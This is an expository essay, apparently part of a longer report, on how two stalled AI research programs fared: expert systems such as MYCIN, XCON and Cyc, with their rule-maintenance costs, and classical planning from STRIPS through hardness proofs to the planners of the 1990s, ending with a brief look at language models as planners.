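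Finding a good substitute for an unreachable goal can take decades. Friedman's theorem about WKL₀ came forty-six years after Gödel's paper. That delay is acceptable in the foundations of mathematics, but a substitute that arrived so late would be useless to a program with a deadline. Alignment researchers who meet an impossibility result therefore need a substitute goal that they can describe now.

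An impossibility proof sometimes leaves a similar goal open. Turing's work implies that no general method can determine, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever take some forbidden action. A project to build a universal safety checker for software would have to give up that goal, but a project to write one particular program and prove that it never takes the action could continue. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, not a proof about a program designed to be provable.

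## Expert systems and the cost of adding and maintaining knowledge

Gödel's theorem showed that Hilbert's goal was out of reach, but most programs that stall are never proved impossible, so their members and funders have to judge from costs and results. Expert systems, computer programs that apply stored knowledge of a narrow subject, are a well-documented case. American universities built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s. Companies adopted them eagerly in the 1980s, but by the early 1990s many of the firms selling them had failed. Nobody had proved that the approach couldn't work, but every piece of knowledge in a program cost money to add and more money to keep correct.

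### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, helped doctors choose treatments for blood infections and meningitis. It stored its knowledge as if-then rules. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number that says how strongly the conclusion follows from the conditions, with 1 for complete certainty. Here are three simplified rules in MYCIN's style:

1. If the organism grows only without air, it is anaerobic (0.8).
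2. If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, it is *Bacteroides* (0.6).
3. If the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the infection entered through the gut, the organism is *Bacteroides* (0.7).

The program works backward from a question. To find out whether the organism is *Bacteroides*, it looks for rules with that conclusion and finds rule 2. One condition of rule 2 is that the organism is anaerobic, so the program looks for rules about that and finds rule 1. It has no rule about how the organism grows, so it asks the doctor.

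Suppose the doctor is certain about the growth and the stain, and gives the rod shape a certainty of 0.9. Rule 1 then makes "anaerobic" 0.8 certain. The program treats a set of conditions as only as certain as the weakest of them, which for rule 2 is 0.8, and multiplies by the rule's own factor:

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

For rule 3, suppose the sample is blood, which is normally sterile, and the doctor gives entry through the gut a certainty of 0.6. The rule contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The program lets this second piece of evidence close 42 percent of the remaining distance to certainty:

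0.48 + 0.42 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.70

It identifies the organism as *Bacteroides* with a certainty of 0.70, then chooses a drug. It can also list the rules it used as an explanation.

MYCIN used a simple reasoning method, and nearly all of its ability lay in its rules. Builders of expert systems concluded from this that intelligent behavior comes more from a large stock of specific knowledge than from clever methods of reasoning. Their target was expert performance on real tasks, and their formalism was usually the if-then rule. Their bridge assumption was that people could put experts' knowledge into this form with a manageable amount of work.

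Early results supported them. *Expert systems – a natural history* (Shadbolt, 1989) describes how researchers removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept the rest as EMYCIN, an empty "shell" that many other people filled with rules about other subjects. The British AI researcher Alan Bundy said in 1987 that a surprising number of commercial problems, such as finding faults in a specialized machine, could be solved with fewer than 100 rules on a personal computer. Under the amended version of Lakatos's test, it is a sign of progress when a formalism solves problems it was not designed for. But these problems were small, and four of six landmark systems that Shadbolt names never got beyond a prototype.

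### Extracting, fitting and revising rules

The best record of how much work it takes to add and maintain rules comes from XCON, a program at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose from hundreds of parts, and orders often left out a cable or combined parts that didn't work together. Staff called technical editors checked each order and drew up the assembly plan. Several attempts to automate the job with ordinary programming had failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began writing a rule-based program to do this work, first called R1 and later XCON.

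McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), describes how he got the rules. He gave the program orders to configure and showed the results to Digital's experts. When they saw a mistake, they explained what the program should have done, and usually mentioned several new, related points. It seemed to him that experts could supply the knowledge only by seeing from the program's mistakes what it lacked. For two parts of the task, the experts swore they had already told him everything relevant, so he wrote those parts as ordinary code. They were wrong, and he later replaced the code with about 25 rules.

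The slow step of adding knowledge to an expert system came to be known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. It also makes the remaining work hard to estimate. When McDermott's program had 250 rules and could handle simple orders, he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, because special situations had taken twice as many as the basic task.

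Experts also disagree. The oil services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret measurements of tilted rock layers in boreholes. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik report in *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* (1986) that the system's builders learned late in the project that their expert worked in a very different style from a number of others in the field.

A new rule has to fit with the rules already there. Suppose a doctor adds a fourth rule to the example: if the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped and the infection entered through the gut, it is *Bacteroides* (0.5). The rule is medically sensible, but rules 2 and 3 already use all of these facts. The program still counts them as new evidence, worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and raises its certainty in the diagnosis from 0.70 to 0.79. The doctor would have to know the other rules to avoid this.

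XCON didn't use certainty factors, but its rules could still interfere with one another. When several rules applied at once, the program often preferred the most specific one, so adding a rule could keep an old one from running even though nobody had changed it. The number of possible pairs of rules grows with the square of the number of rules. With 750 rules there are about 281,000 pairs, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, and McDermott grouped the rules by subtask partly so that each rule could rely on more assumptions. In 1981, when the program had about 850 rules, he reported that major new abilities had required almost no change to existing rules.

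A correct rule can also become useless when the world changes. Bobrow and colleagues describe Darn, a Xerox system for diagnosing faults in a computer disk unit. Repairs to the unit were taking up 30 to 50 percent of a repair group's resources. The builders worked on Darn for three months and then had to stop for three months. By the time they resumed, the company had replaced the disk unit with one that had a single circuit board, which a technician could just swap.

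Even a program whose rules are all correct can be brittle, meaning that it does well on the cases its builders foresaw but fails abruptly on others, often without any sign that something is wrong. Bobrow and colleagues note that MYCIN had no model of the body, of how a disease produces symptoms, or of why a treatment works. The three rules above would identify the organism just as confidently if the sample came from a mislabeled tube, because no rule covers labels. A builder can add a rule about labels, but other omissions will always remain.

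### XCON's costs and savings

XCON's builders and other researchers published figures for its size over eight years. The later figures come from Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984), an account from inside Digital, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* by Soloway and colleagues (1987).

| Date of count or report | Rules | Work involved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | About three person-months | McDermott |
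| September 1979 | 750 | Less than one person-year in all, including testing that autumn | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 500 | A rewrite that took four person-months | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | A group of 12 at Digital to run and extend the program | McDermott |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Upkeep "probably" the largest cost of an expert system | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | More than 50 person-years since the first prototype | Bobrow and colleagues |
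| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year | Soloway and colleagues |

The labor needed per rule rose steeply. McDermott produced the first 750 rules in less than one person-year. The next 2,750 or so took more than 50 person-years, which is at most 55 rules per person-year, or about a fourteenth of the earlier rate. This comparison overstates the slowdown, because the later work also included rewriting old rules, collecting data on parts, and fitting the program into the company's routines. Digital still had to pay for this other work to get a larger program that people could use.

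The yearly changes set a limit on growth. Suppose a team can write or revise *W* rules a year, and a fraction *r* of the existing rules needs revision each year. A program with *N* rules then takes up *rN* of the team's capacity, and the program stops growing when upkeep takes all of it:

*N* = *W* / *r*

If *r* is one half, a team that can handle 3,100 rules a year can maintain a program of 6,200 rules but has no capacity left to add more. If each change also takes longer as the program grows, the limit is lower. Soloway and colleagues wrote that XCON was becoming harder to change, although it still performed satisfactorily. By then Digital was writing a successor in RIME, a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

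XCON was still a good investment. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. A course text from the University of Auckland gives Digital's own claim as about $40 million. Both figures are secondhand, but they fit what Bobrow and colleagues heard, that XCON repaid its development cost every few months. If a person-year cost Digital $150,000, which is a guess, 50 person-years cost $7.5 million, and savings of $25 million a year would cover that in under four months.

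Rising upkeep cost is therefore not enough reason to stop. Digital could afford the upkeep because the rules addressed an expensive bottleneck and served tens of thousands of orders. A company with a few hundred cases a year would have done similar work on each rule for far less gain. The figures counted more heavily against the larger claim that stored knowledge leads to general intelligence, because a general program would need vastly more rules than XCON, covering subjects that also change.

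### What insiders said before the decline

These signs would be easy to pick out in hindsight, so the dates of the warnings matter. In 1981, when XCON looked like a triumph, McDermott wrote that adding knowledge bit by bit was likely to make a program convoluted and harder for people to understand. Rewriting XCON had cut its rules from 750 to 500, and he expected it to need more rewriting. In 1982, Randall Davis wrote in *Expert Systems: Where Are We?* that the rule-based approach had received so much attention that it was a good time to review what the field knew. In 1984, Polit warned companies that an expert system soon becomes obsolete if nobody updates it, and that updating it required special training.

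Bobrow and colleagues gave the most specific advice in 1986. They thought expert systems suited routine tasks that take an expert an hour or two, and that longer tasks were usually too open-ended. They advised builders to avoid problems that depend on common sense, which they called "a tar pit". They listed understanding English, complex causes and human intentions among the things the technology could not yet handle. The same year, Luc Steels told a British conference that existing systems had only surface rules of the form "if you see X, do Y" and needed a deeper model of their subject.

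So an attentive reader in 1986 could have known that expert systems worked on narrow tasks and would always need upkeep, and that common sense was out of reach. None of these writers said the field was about to shrink. Bobrow and colleagues called XCON a real success story, and Steels wanted a second generation of systems.

### Forecasts and sales

Business forecasters paid little attention to such limits. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, reproduces a 1985 projection that expert system sales would grow from $74 million that year to $570 million in 1989 and $810 million in 1990. The whole AI market, including specialized computers, was projected to reach $4.2 billion. More than 7,500 people attended the main international AI conference in Los Angeles in 1985, and Gaines recalls the atmosphere of a rock concert. Critical government reviews had led to cuts in AI funding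 in the 1970s, and many researchers now thought industry had proved the critics wrong.

Cutter Information Corp.'s trade newsletter *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimated American sales in 1989 at about $30 million for mid-sized tools and $22 million for mainframe tools. The $52 million total is less than a tenth of the $570 million projected for that year, though the comparison isn't exact because the two estimates leave out the cheapest tools and the projection may have covered more kinds of product. Gill (whose survey of abandoned systems is described below) also put the actual AI market at about a tenth of a predicted $4 billion.

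The newsletter's own forecasts, made only a year ahead, had also been too high. It had forecast 1989 sales of 7,000 mid-sized tools and 400 mainframe tools, but actual sales were about 4,500 and about 237. Even so, it judged the market to be the healthiest it had been in three years. Buyers were growing more confident, several hundred larger systems and several thousand smaller ones were in use, and it was mostly vendors that were struggling.

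A market can therefore disappoint investors even when the technology is useful. Forecasts by people selling a technology are poor evidence of what its researchers had promised, and a missed forecast is weak evidence that research has stalled. The vendors' trouble did affect research in one way, because companies that had expected quick growth cut their commitments when it didn't come.

### Why companies abandoned their systems

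Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced what happened between 1987 and 1992 to an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a catalog compiled in 1987. Gill located the systems by telephone and collected detailed information on each. Companies had abandoned most of them or let them fall into disuse, but about a third continued to thrive.

Gill then used statistics and the respondents' accounts to analyze why many systems had short lives. The causes were mostly management problems, not failure to meet technical or economic objectives. Users did not accept a system, the company could not keep the people who had built it, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organization's priorities changed.

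The survival rate is hard to interpret without a similar figure for ordinary business software, much of which companies also abandon within five years. The catalog was a list of publicized successes, so it probably shows expert systems at their best. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives a more favorable picture, with published records of 440 systems in use. But companies tend to publish when a system is new and working, so that count can't show how many lasted.

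Some of Gill's four reasons are clearly organizational, but at least two may be how managers saw the difficulty of maintaining the rules. If a company leaves a line of business, it also drops the expert system, however good the rules are. But losing a developer ends a system only if nobody else can maintain what the developer wrote, and McDermott had warned that rules added bit by bit become hard for maintainers to understand. At Digital, maintainers needed about three months of practice with the programming language before they could change the rules properly. Digital could afford to hire and train a dozen people, but a firm whose system depended on one or two enthusiasts would have recorded the same problem as a failure to retain staff.

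A smaller but more technically detailed study from Nokia, *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002), followed eight systems that the researchers had helped to build between 1986 and 1990. One, RFT, was meant to collect design rules for radio circuits from experienced engineers. Building a prototype was fairly easy, but updating the rules became a problem, and only the graphical interface stayed in use. In a project planning tool, users mostly ignored the automatic scheduling and moved tasks by hand. A third system, DXCON, configured several hundred deliveries of telephone equipment and ended only when that business shrank. The researchers were judging their own work and chose long-lived systems, so their sample is weak evidence of how often expert systems fail. It does show organizational and technical causes operating side by side.

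Other studies give the organization a large role but disagree on the details. *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success* (Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal, 1995) recommended shaping users' expectations, choosing experts carefully, and matching the tools to the problem. A 1996 study of 130 systems at the chemical company DuPont, which Nurminen and colleagues summarize, found no clear effect of managerial support. It also found none for problem difficulty, but most of those systems were very small and had a single developer, so the difficulties of a program like XCON would hardly have arisen.

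### Cyc and the reply that more knowledge would help

Defenders of the approach could answer that brittle programs knew too little. A person who meets an unfamiliar case falls back on common sense, and a program with enough common sense should do the same. It should also be easier to teach, because it would already understand most of the words in a new rule. Defenders would therefore expect adding knowledge to take less work as a program grows, whereas with XCON it took more.

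Douglas Lenat set out to test this in 1984 with Cyc, a project that people have since compared MIRI to. It began at MCC, a consortium of American technology companies in Austin, Texas. In 1986, Lenat and two colleagues argued that common sense would solve both brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Their staff would write down by hand the everyday facts that are too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia, such as that people stay dead once they die. The plan was that after about ten years of this, by the mid-1990s, Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading, with people as its tutors.

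In 1995 Lenat reported that about 100 person-years on Cyc had produced roughly a million hand-written axioms, or about 10,000 per person-year. The project, by then in a company called Cycorp, went on adding knowledge by hand. In a 2025 history, the writer Yuxi Liu put the totals over four decades at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is about 15,000 assertions per person-year. The two counts may not cover quite the same things, but the rate should have risen many times over if Cyc had begun to learn mainly by reading.

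Cyc had paying users. The Cleveland Clinic used it to help medical researchers search patient records, and US government agencies funded applications. In a trial in the early 2000s called Project Halo, Cycorp and two other teams each encoded 70 pages of a high school chemistry syllabus. All three systems scored about as well as the median human student, but the encoding cost about $10,000 a page. The other teams did at least as well as Cycorp without a comparable store of common-sense knowledge, which casts doubt on the claim that such a store makes new subjects easier to add.

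Cycorp kept most of Cyc private, so outsiders could rarely test it. Lenat maintained until his death in 2023 that hand-written knowledge had advantages. That year, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models, arguing that Cyc, unlike the models, could show each step of its reasoning. By then language models had learned from text, without anybody writing rules, much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc was supposed to have by the mid-1990s.

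Lenat had made his project unusually easy to test by saying in advance what should happen and roughly when. A funder who checked in 1995 would have found a program with an impressive number of axioms that still depended on people to write them. A delay of a year or two would have meant little. But the forecast followed directly from the project's central claim, so each further year of hand entry counted against that claim, even as the number of axioms kept rising.

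### Where rules are still in use

Rule-based systems remain common in business software, usually under other names. Gaines attributes the renaming to a pattern that the British AI pioneer Donald Michie had noticed, in which people stop calling a program AI once they understand how it solves a problem. Neuron Data, which made a popular expert system tool, became Blaze Software and sold "business rules" products. Banks, insurers and tax software companies still run rules of this kind.

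Gaines also describes a system at the drug company Eli Lilly that monitored fermentation tanks. It relieved an expert of 40 hours of work a month, and paged him or an assistant when it detected a problem or an uncertain case. The task was narrow, and a person handled the cases the rules didn't cover.

Business rules avoid much of the older systems' expense because the knowledge is often already written down in a tax code, a building code or a company manual, so the builder doesn't have to get it from an expert by correcting one mistake at a time. Such systems can still be difficult to maintain. One example is MATIAS, a loan system that Nokia's group built for a Finnish bank, which took most of its knowledge from existing loan policy documents but needed a few thousand rules.

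## Classical planning: simplified problems, hardness proofs and a later recovery

Expert systems were expensive to build because somebody had to supply thousands of pieces of knowledge. Classical planning, another branch of AI from the same period, needs far less knowledge. A person describes a starting situation, a goal and the available actions, and a program called a planner works out which to take and in what order. Its founders hoped that one general planner could handle any subject and direct a robot. By the late 1980s some leading researchers thought the approach was a mistake, and theorists were proving that the general problem is extremely hard. Within about ten years planners had improved greatly, but at a narrower task than the founders had in mind.

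### Describing actions in STRIPS

The main assumptions of classical planning are that the planner knows the starting situation completely, that every action has a certain and known effect, and that nothing changes unless the agent (the robot or program that carries out the plan) changes it. A plan can then be a list of actions, written in full before the agent starts.

Most planners describe actions in a way that comes from STRIPS, a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote at Stanford Research Institute. It planned for Shakey, a robot that pushed large painted blocks around specially prepared rooms. The project's sponsors, named in Nilsson and Fikes (1970), *STRIPS*, were the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency and NASA. The original program, which Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in the journal version of *STRIPS*, described, stored situations as logical formulas and used a theorem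 prover to reason about them. In the simpler form that became standard, a situation is a set of facts and each action has three lists. The preconditions must be true before the action, the add list contains the facts that become true, and the delete list contains the facts that stop being true. If *S* is the set of facts before the action, the set afterward is

(*S* − delete list) ∪ add list

The usual example is a table with some blocks on it. The agent can move one block at a time, and only a block that is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Suppose C is on A, while A and B are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Three actions achieve it:

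| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move C from A to the table | C is on A, C is clear | C is on the table, A is clear | C is on A |
| Move B from the table to C | B is on the table, B is clear, C is clear | B is on C | B is on the table, C is clear |
| Move A from the table to B | A is on the table, A is clear, B is clear | A is on B | A is on the table, B is clear |

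Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements: one with every block on the table, six with a tower of two beside a single block, and six with a tower of three. A program could try all 13, but five blocks have 501 arrangements and ten have 58,941,091. At a million arrangements a second, a program would need about a minute for ten blocks and about ten million years for twenty. A useful planner therefore has to find a plan while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements.

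### The frame problem

The three lists also dealt with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described in 1969. In ordinary logic, the statement that moving C to the table makes A clear does not imply that B stays where it was, or that the blocks keep their colors. With 50 kinds of action and 100 kinds of fact, it could take nearly 5,000 additional statements to specify what each action leaves unchanged.

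STRIPS avoided the frame problem with the rule that every fact not on an action's delete list carries over. This lets a planner work out what an action does with little computation, but only if the lists contain every change and the changes are always the same. *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985) gives examples that break these conditions. If block B is on block A and a robot moves A to another room, B goes too, but a fixed list for "move A" can't include whatever happens to be on top of A. Similarly, if a block has room on top for two others, the room left after the robot puts one there depends on how much there was before, which a fixed list can't express either.

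David Chapman, then a graduate student at MIT, wrote that such restrictions made his own planner, TWEAK, "almost useless as a real-world planner". TWEAK could barely describe a world of identical cubes and could not describe one with blocks of different sizes, which a planner from 1973 had used.

### A failure with three blocks

That 1973 planner was HACKER, by Gerald Sussman at MIT. It worked on one goal at a time, on the assumption that the goals would not interfere much. This method fails on the three-block problem above. If the program first puts B on C, then A is at the bottom of the pile and can't move. If it first moves C away and puts A on B, then B can't move. Either way, it has to undo the first goal to reach the second. Researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, although Allen Brown thought of it.

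Better planners followed quickly. Two programs from 1974 could insert a new step earlier in a plan, and in 1975 Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH left the order of steps open until it found a reason to fix it. A block can't be moved while another is on top of it, so C has to move before B is put on it, and B has to move before A is put on it, which gives the order C, B, A.

Chapman thought planning was unusual in AI because its researchers duplicated and extended one another's work. But progress on problems with several goals stopped for about six years, a period he called "the great drought". The existing programs were also hard to understand. Chapman read Sacerdoti's account four times and wrote three mistaken versions before he had one that worked, and he still didn't know why it worked. He wrote TWEAK to find out. He showed that all the planners of this kind worked in essentially the same way, and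 he proved that TWEAK's plans were correct and that it would find a plan whenever one existed.

By 1985 the program had a shared problem, a series of improvements and a correctness proof, but its best-understood planner could describe little outside the blocks world. The blocks world was a toy problem, a simplified problem that researchers use to develop methods they hope will work on harder ones. The improvements did little to test that hope, which was the program's bridge assumption.

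Success on a toy problem is also weak evidence because the problem may have a shortcut. Any blocks problem can be solved by moving every block to the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. This takes at most two moves per block, or 20 moves for ten blocks, even though ten blocks have millions of possible arrangements. A program that stacks ten blocks may therefore have no general ability to plan. Failure is more informative because goals interfere with one another in real tasks too, so a method that fails on three blocks was certain to have trouble elsewhere.

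### What the hardness proofs showed

Chapman also studied actions whose effects depend on the situation. He proved that if a plan contains such actions and the order of its steps is still partly open, deciding whether a given fact must be true at some point in the plan is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. He also proved that planning with such actions is undecidable, so no program can solve every case, even with unlimited time.

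Planning is hard even with plain STRIPS actions. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though solving them may take an enormous amount of time. Bylander (1991), in *Complexity Results for Planning*, had shown that the problem is still PSPACE-complete even when the actions are simplified so that each has at most two preconditions, neither of them negative, and two effects.

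Part of the reason is that a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. Suppose *n* numbered switches are all off, and the goal is to have them all on. The agent may turn on switch *k* only if *k* is off and all lower-numbered switches are on, and doing so turns the lower-numbered ones off. Only one action is possible at each step, and the switches step through the binary numbers in order, so the plan has 2^*n* − 1 steps. That is 7 steps for three switches and more than a billion for thirty.

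Gödel's theorem ruled out the kind of consistency proof Hilbert wanted. A worst-case result like Bylander's is much weaker. If PSPACE-complete problems have no fast general solution, as nearly all experts assume, then any planner will be slow on some problems. The result doesn't show how common those problems are or whether anybody wants to solve them. Few people need to solve problems like the thirty switches above. The blocks world is an easy special case if any plan will do, although finding the shortest plan is NP-hard.

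Chapman saw three ways to respond to his theorems. Researchers could hope that practical cases would be easy, accept planners that sometimes produce faulty plans, or give up on a single planner for every subject and have users supply special methods for each one. He suspected that practical cases would not be easy, but he rightly called the question empirical, since a theorem about the worst case could not answer it.

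### McDermott's critique and the replies

Planning belonged to a wider effort that its critics called logicism. Logicists wanted to write down in logic what a program needs to know before writing the program itself, which would then reach its conclusions largely by deduction. The best-known attack on this idea is "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987) by Drew McDermott of Yale University, who is not the John McDermott who wrote XCON. The paper carried extra weight because, as Reichgelt (1987) noted in a review, McDermott had been a logicist himself.

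McDermott argued that deduction accounts for little of how people think. Someone who finds an empty soda cup concludes that somebody drank the soda, but this is a guess at the best explanation, not a deduction. He also argued that planning does not consist of proving that a plan will work. He then considered the standard defenses of logicism and found each inadequate. According to one defense, a second set of rules could specify how a program should use its knowledge. He answered that if such rules could do anything at all, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all".

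Another defense relied on non-monotonic logic, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Its supporters hoped to solve the frame problem with a single rule that facts stay true unless there is a reason for them to change. In 1986 Steve Hanks and McDermott tried this rule on a short story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at Fred. The gun should stay loaded during the wait, so Fred should die. But the logic also allowed a version in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded and Fred lives. Exactly one fact changes against the rule in each version: Fred stops being alive in the first, and the gun stops being loaded in the second. The rule therefore gave no reason to prefer the sensible version.

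McCarthy, who had founded the logical approach to AI, answered point by point in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). His group had already produced two systems that handled Fred's death correctly. He wrote that if McDermott found a harder case, it might take years to solve, but "We logicists will keep at it". He added that the only real way to beat the logicists was to find a much better method that wasn't logic in disguise.

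McCarthy agreed that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know independently of how they use it, and that serious problems remained even in toy worlds. He thought a good logical treatment of everyday physics would take years and probably "a touch of genius". He held that planning within a model is very like proving that the plan will work, but granted that deciding whether the model fits the world takes other kinds of reasoning. So he and McDermott largely agreed that the proofs did not establish the bridge assumption, but they differed over how much that mattered.

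Other replies accepted more of the criticism. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott hadn't gone far enough. In their view, logic was good for checking a line of reasoning but not for finding one, and writing down knowledge without testing it in a program was a retreat from scientific method. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott about deduction but found him too gloomy. Doyle argued that researchers could still specify a system exactly before building it if they specified its preferences and plans as well as its beliefs.

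McCarthy's persistence with the frame problem was eventually rewarded. In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter showed how to replace the thousands of statements with one for each kind of fact: a fact is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false. In the earlier example, 100 statements replace nearly 5,000. The solution came twenty-two years after McCarthy and Hayes described the problem, and it still relies on the assumption that somebody can list everything that changes a fact.

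### The case from robotics

In October 1987 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funded much of this work, held a workshop in Santa Cruz to look for new directions. McDermott led a session on carrying out plans and summarized it in Swartout's *DARPA Santa Cruz Workshop on Planning* (1988). Experience with robots, he wrote, had shown that the level of detail at which planners traditionally worked was of no interest by itself. A command to put A on B is useless to a robot that can't find A, grip it, carry it without hitting anything and check that it arrived. Just getting a vehicle to follow a road had taken more hours of work than all research on planning.

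Some researchers wanted to do without plans. Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots from layers of simple behaviors that connected sensors to motors, with no central model of the world. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) described a program that played a video game by continually deciding what to do next, also without such a model. By then Chapman had given up on the kind of planner he had proved correct two years earlier.

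Matthew Ginsberg objected that a system which reacts without planning needs a stored response for every situation, and that the number of situations grows exponentially. He challenged such systems to stack blocks so that they spelled "fruitcake". Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) with Blockhead, a program he had written in a day. It copies any tower of blocks by moving a few markers around an image. One marks the next block to copy, another marks a block with the same letter, and a third marks the top of any pile on that block so that the program can clear it away. Chapman's example had 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ orders, but Blockhead made its decisions with a circuit of only 152 logic gates.

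Chapman's general answer to Ginsberg was that counting possible inputs can't show that a task is infeasible. By the same argument, vision would be impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a program can exploit. This is a good reply, but defenders of planning could have used it too. In the same article, Chapman dismissed classical planning as inherently requiring too much computation, partly because of worst-case proofs that also fail to account for structure.

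Blockhead's success was also on a toy problem. Chapman acknowledged that its "visual system" read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation instead of processing images. Blockhead also relied on having plenty of table space, which makes it possible to copy a tower without planning ahead.

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, disputed the claim that planning and internal models are irrelevant to everyday activity. Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, argued that researchers can test an agent in a real environment without a robot, because operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them are much cheaper. The classical assumptions are also closer to true in these environments, since a program can often read the exact state of a database and a command usually does what its manual says.

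### How planners recovered

The recovery came from new algorithms for the old problem. In 1992 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed the method behind a planner called SATPLAN, which turns planning into a puzzle about yes-or-no variables. The user first fixes the number of steps. There is one variable for every fact at every moment, such as "B is on C after step 2", and one for every action at every step. The conditions are that the starting facts hold at the beginning and the goals at the end, that each action has its preconditions, and that a fact changes only if some action changes it. A general-purpose program called a SAT solver then searches for values that meet all the conditions. The Sussman anomaly has no solution with one or two steps and exactly one with three. By 1996 the method was solving problems that specialized planners could not, and it improved whenever SAT solvers did,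 including through work unrelated to planning.

Graphplan, which Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst published in 1995, first works out roughly which facts could be true after each step and which pairs of facts can't be true together. In the anomaly, A could be on B after two steps, or B could be on C, but not both, because getting A onto B takes one step to move C and another to move A. Graphplan can therefore rule out every two-step plan without trying any of them.

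The third method, heuristic search, uses an estimate of the distance to the goal to decide which situations to explore first. A common way to get this estimate is to ignore the delete lists. Facts then only accumulate, so a plan is easy to find, and its length is the estimate. The anomaly's starting position allows three moves. The simplified problem takes two more steps after moving C to the table, and three after moving B onto C or C onto B. The estimate is therefore lowest for the correct move, which HACKER's approach had trouble finding. The estimate can be wrong (after B moves onto C, the true distance is four), but it takes little computation and works across many subjects.

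McDermott was one of the inventors of this method, and in 1996 he published a planner that used such an estimate. Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner developed the idea independently. McDermott also led the committee that designed PDDL, a common language for describing planning problems, and ran the first international planning competition in 1998. In the first round, Bonet and Geffner's planner solved more problems than its rivals, which used Graphplan or SAT methods, though its plans were often longer. Heuristic planners dominated the competitions that followed. In lectures in the early 2000s, the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati said that planners had once needed minutes to find plans of six to ten actions and now found plans of a hundred actions in seconds.

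### What had changed

The formalism hardly changed. At its core, PDDL describes actions by their preconditions and effects, much as STRIPS did in 1971. Bylander's theorem remained true, and the new planners still failed on some problems. The algorithms had changed most, so the earlier lack of progress came from a shortage of good search methods rather than a limit of the formalism. Nobody could have inferred this from the hardness proofs, and the critics of the 1980s had not predicted it.

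The benchmarks changed too. Researchers had mostly tested planners on problems they chose themselves, often involving blocks. Now competition organizers chose problems from many subjects, including new subjects each time, and every planner ran on the same set. This largely answers the objection to Lakatos's amended test, that researchers can search afterward for a problem their formalism happens to solve. A planner that does well on a subject its developers had never seen was probably not built around it.

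The field had become less ambitious. Nobody in the competitions was trying to control a robot or reproduce common sense, and a person had already turned each task into facts and actions before the planner started. The critics had been right that much of the difficulty lies in this step. Planning has succeeded where the step is easy or somebody has already done it. The characters in *F.E.A.R.*, a 2005 video game, use a planner modeled on STRIPS to decide how to attack the player, which works because the game has exact information about its own world. Richer planners have also been used in real machines. In May 1999 NASA's Remote Agent software, which combined a planner with a component that reacted to events, controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for short periods. Remote Agent was the kind of hybrid that Chapman had called useless ten years earlier, though it needed a more elaborate description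 of time and resources than STRIPS allows.

Whether a funder in 1987 should have stopped supporting planning research depended on the goal. If the goal was a robot that could act in an ordinary room, McDermott's report from Santa Cruz was a good reason to move money toward sensing and control, and the later success of planners does not make that decision look wrong. But stopping would have been a mistake for a funder who wanted a general method for problems that people can already describe exactly. The warning signs were the same in both cases. The 1987 evidence did not support a confident forecast of recovery either. One encouraging sign was that the workshop's participants had expected the oldest methods to have little to offer and came away thinking the opposite.

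### Language models as planners

In the 2020s large language models, which learn from text and were not designed for planning, became a rival to classical planners. At first they planned badly. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 12 percent of their test problems. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) still found that even the best models it tested were not robust planners, and recommended combining them with classical ones.

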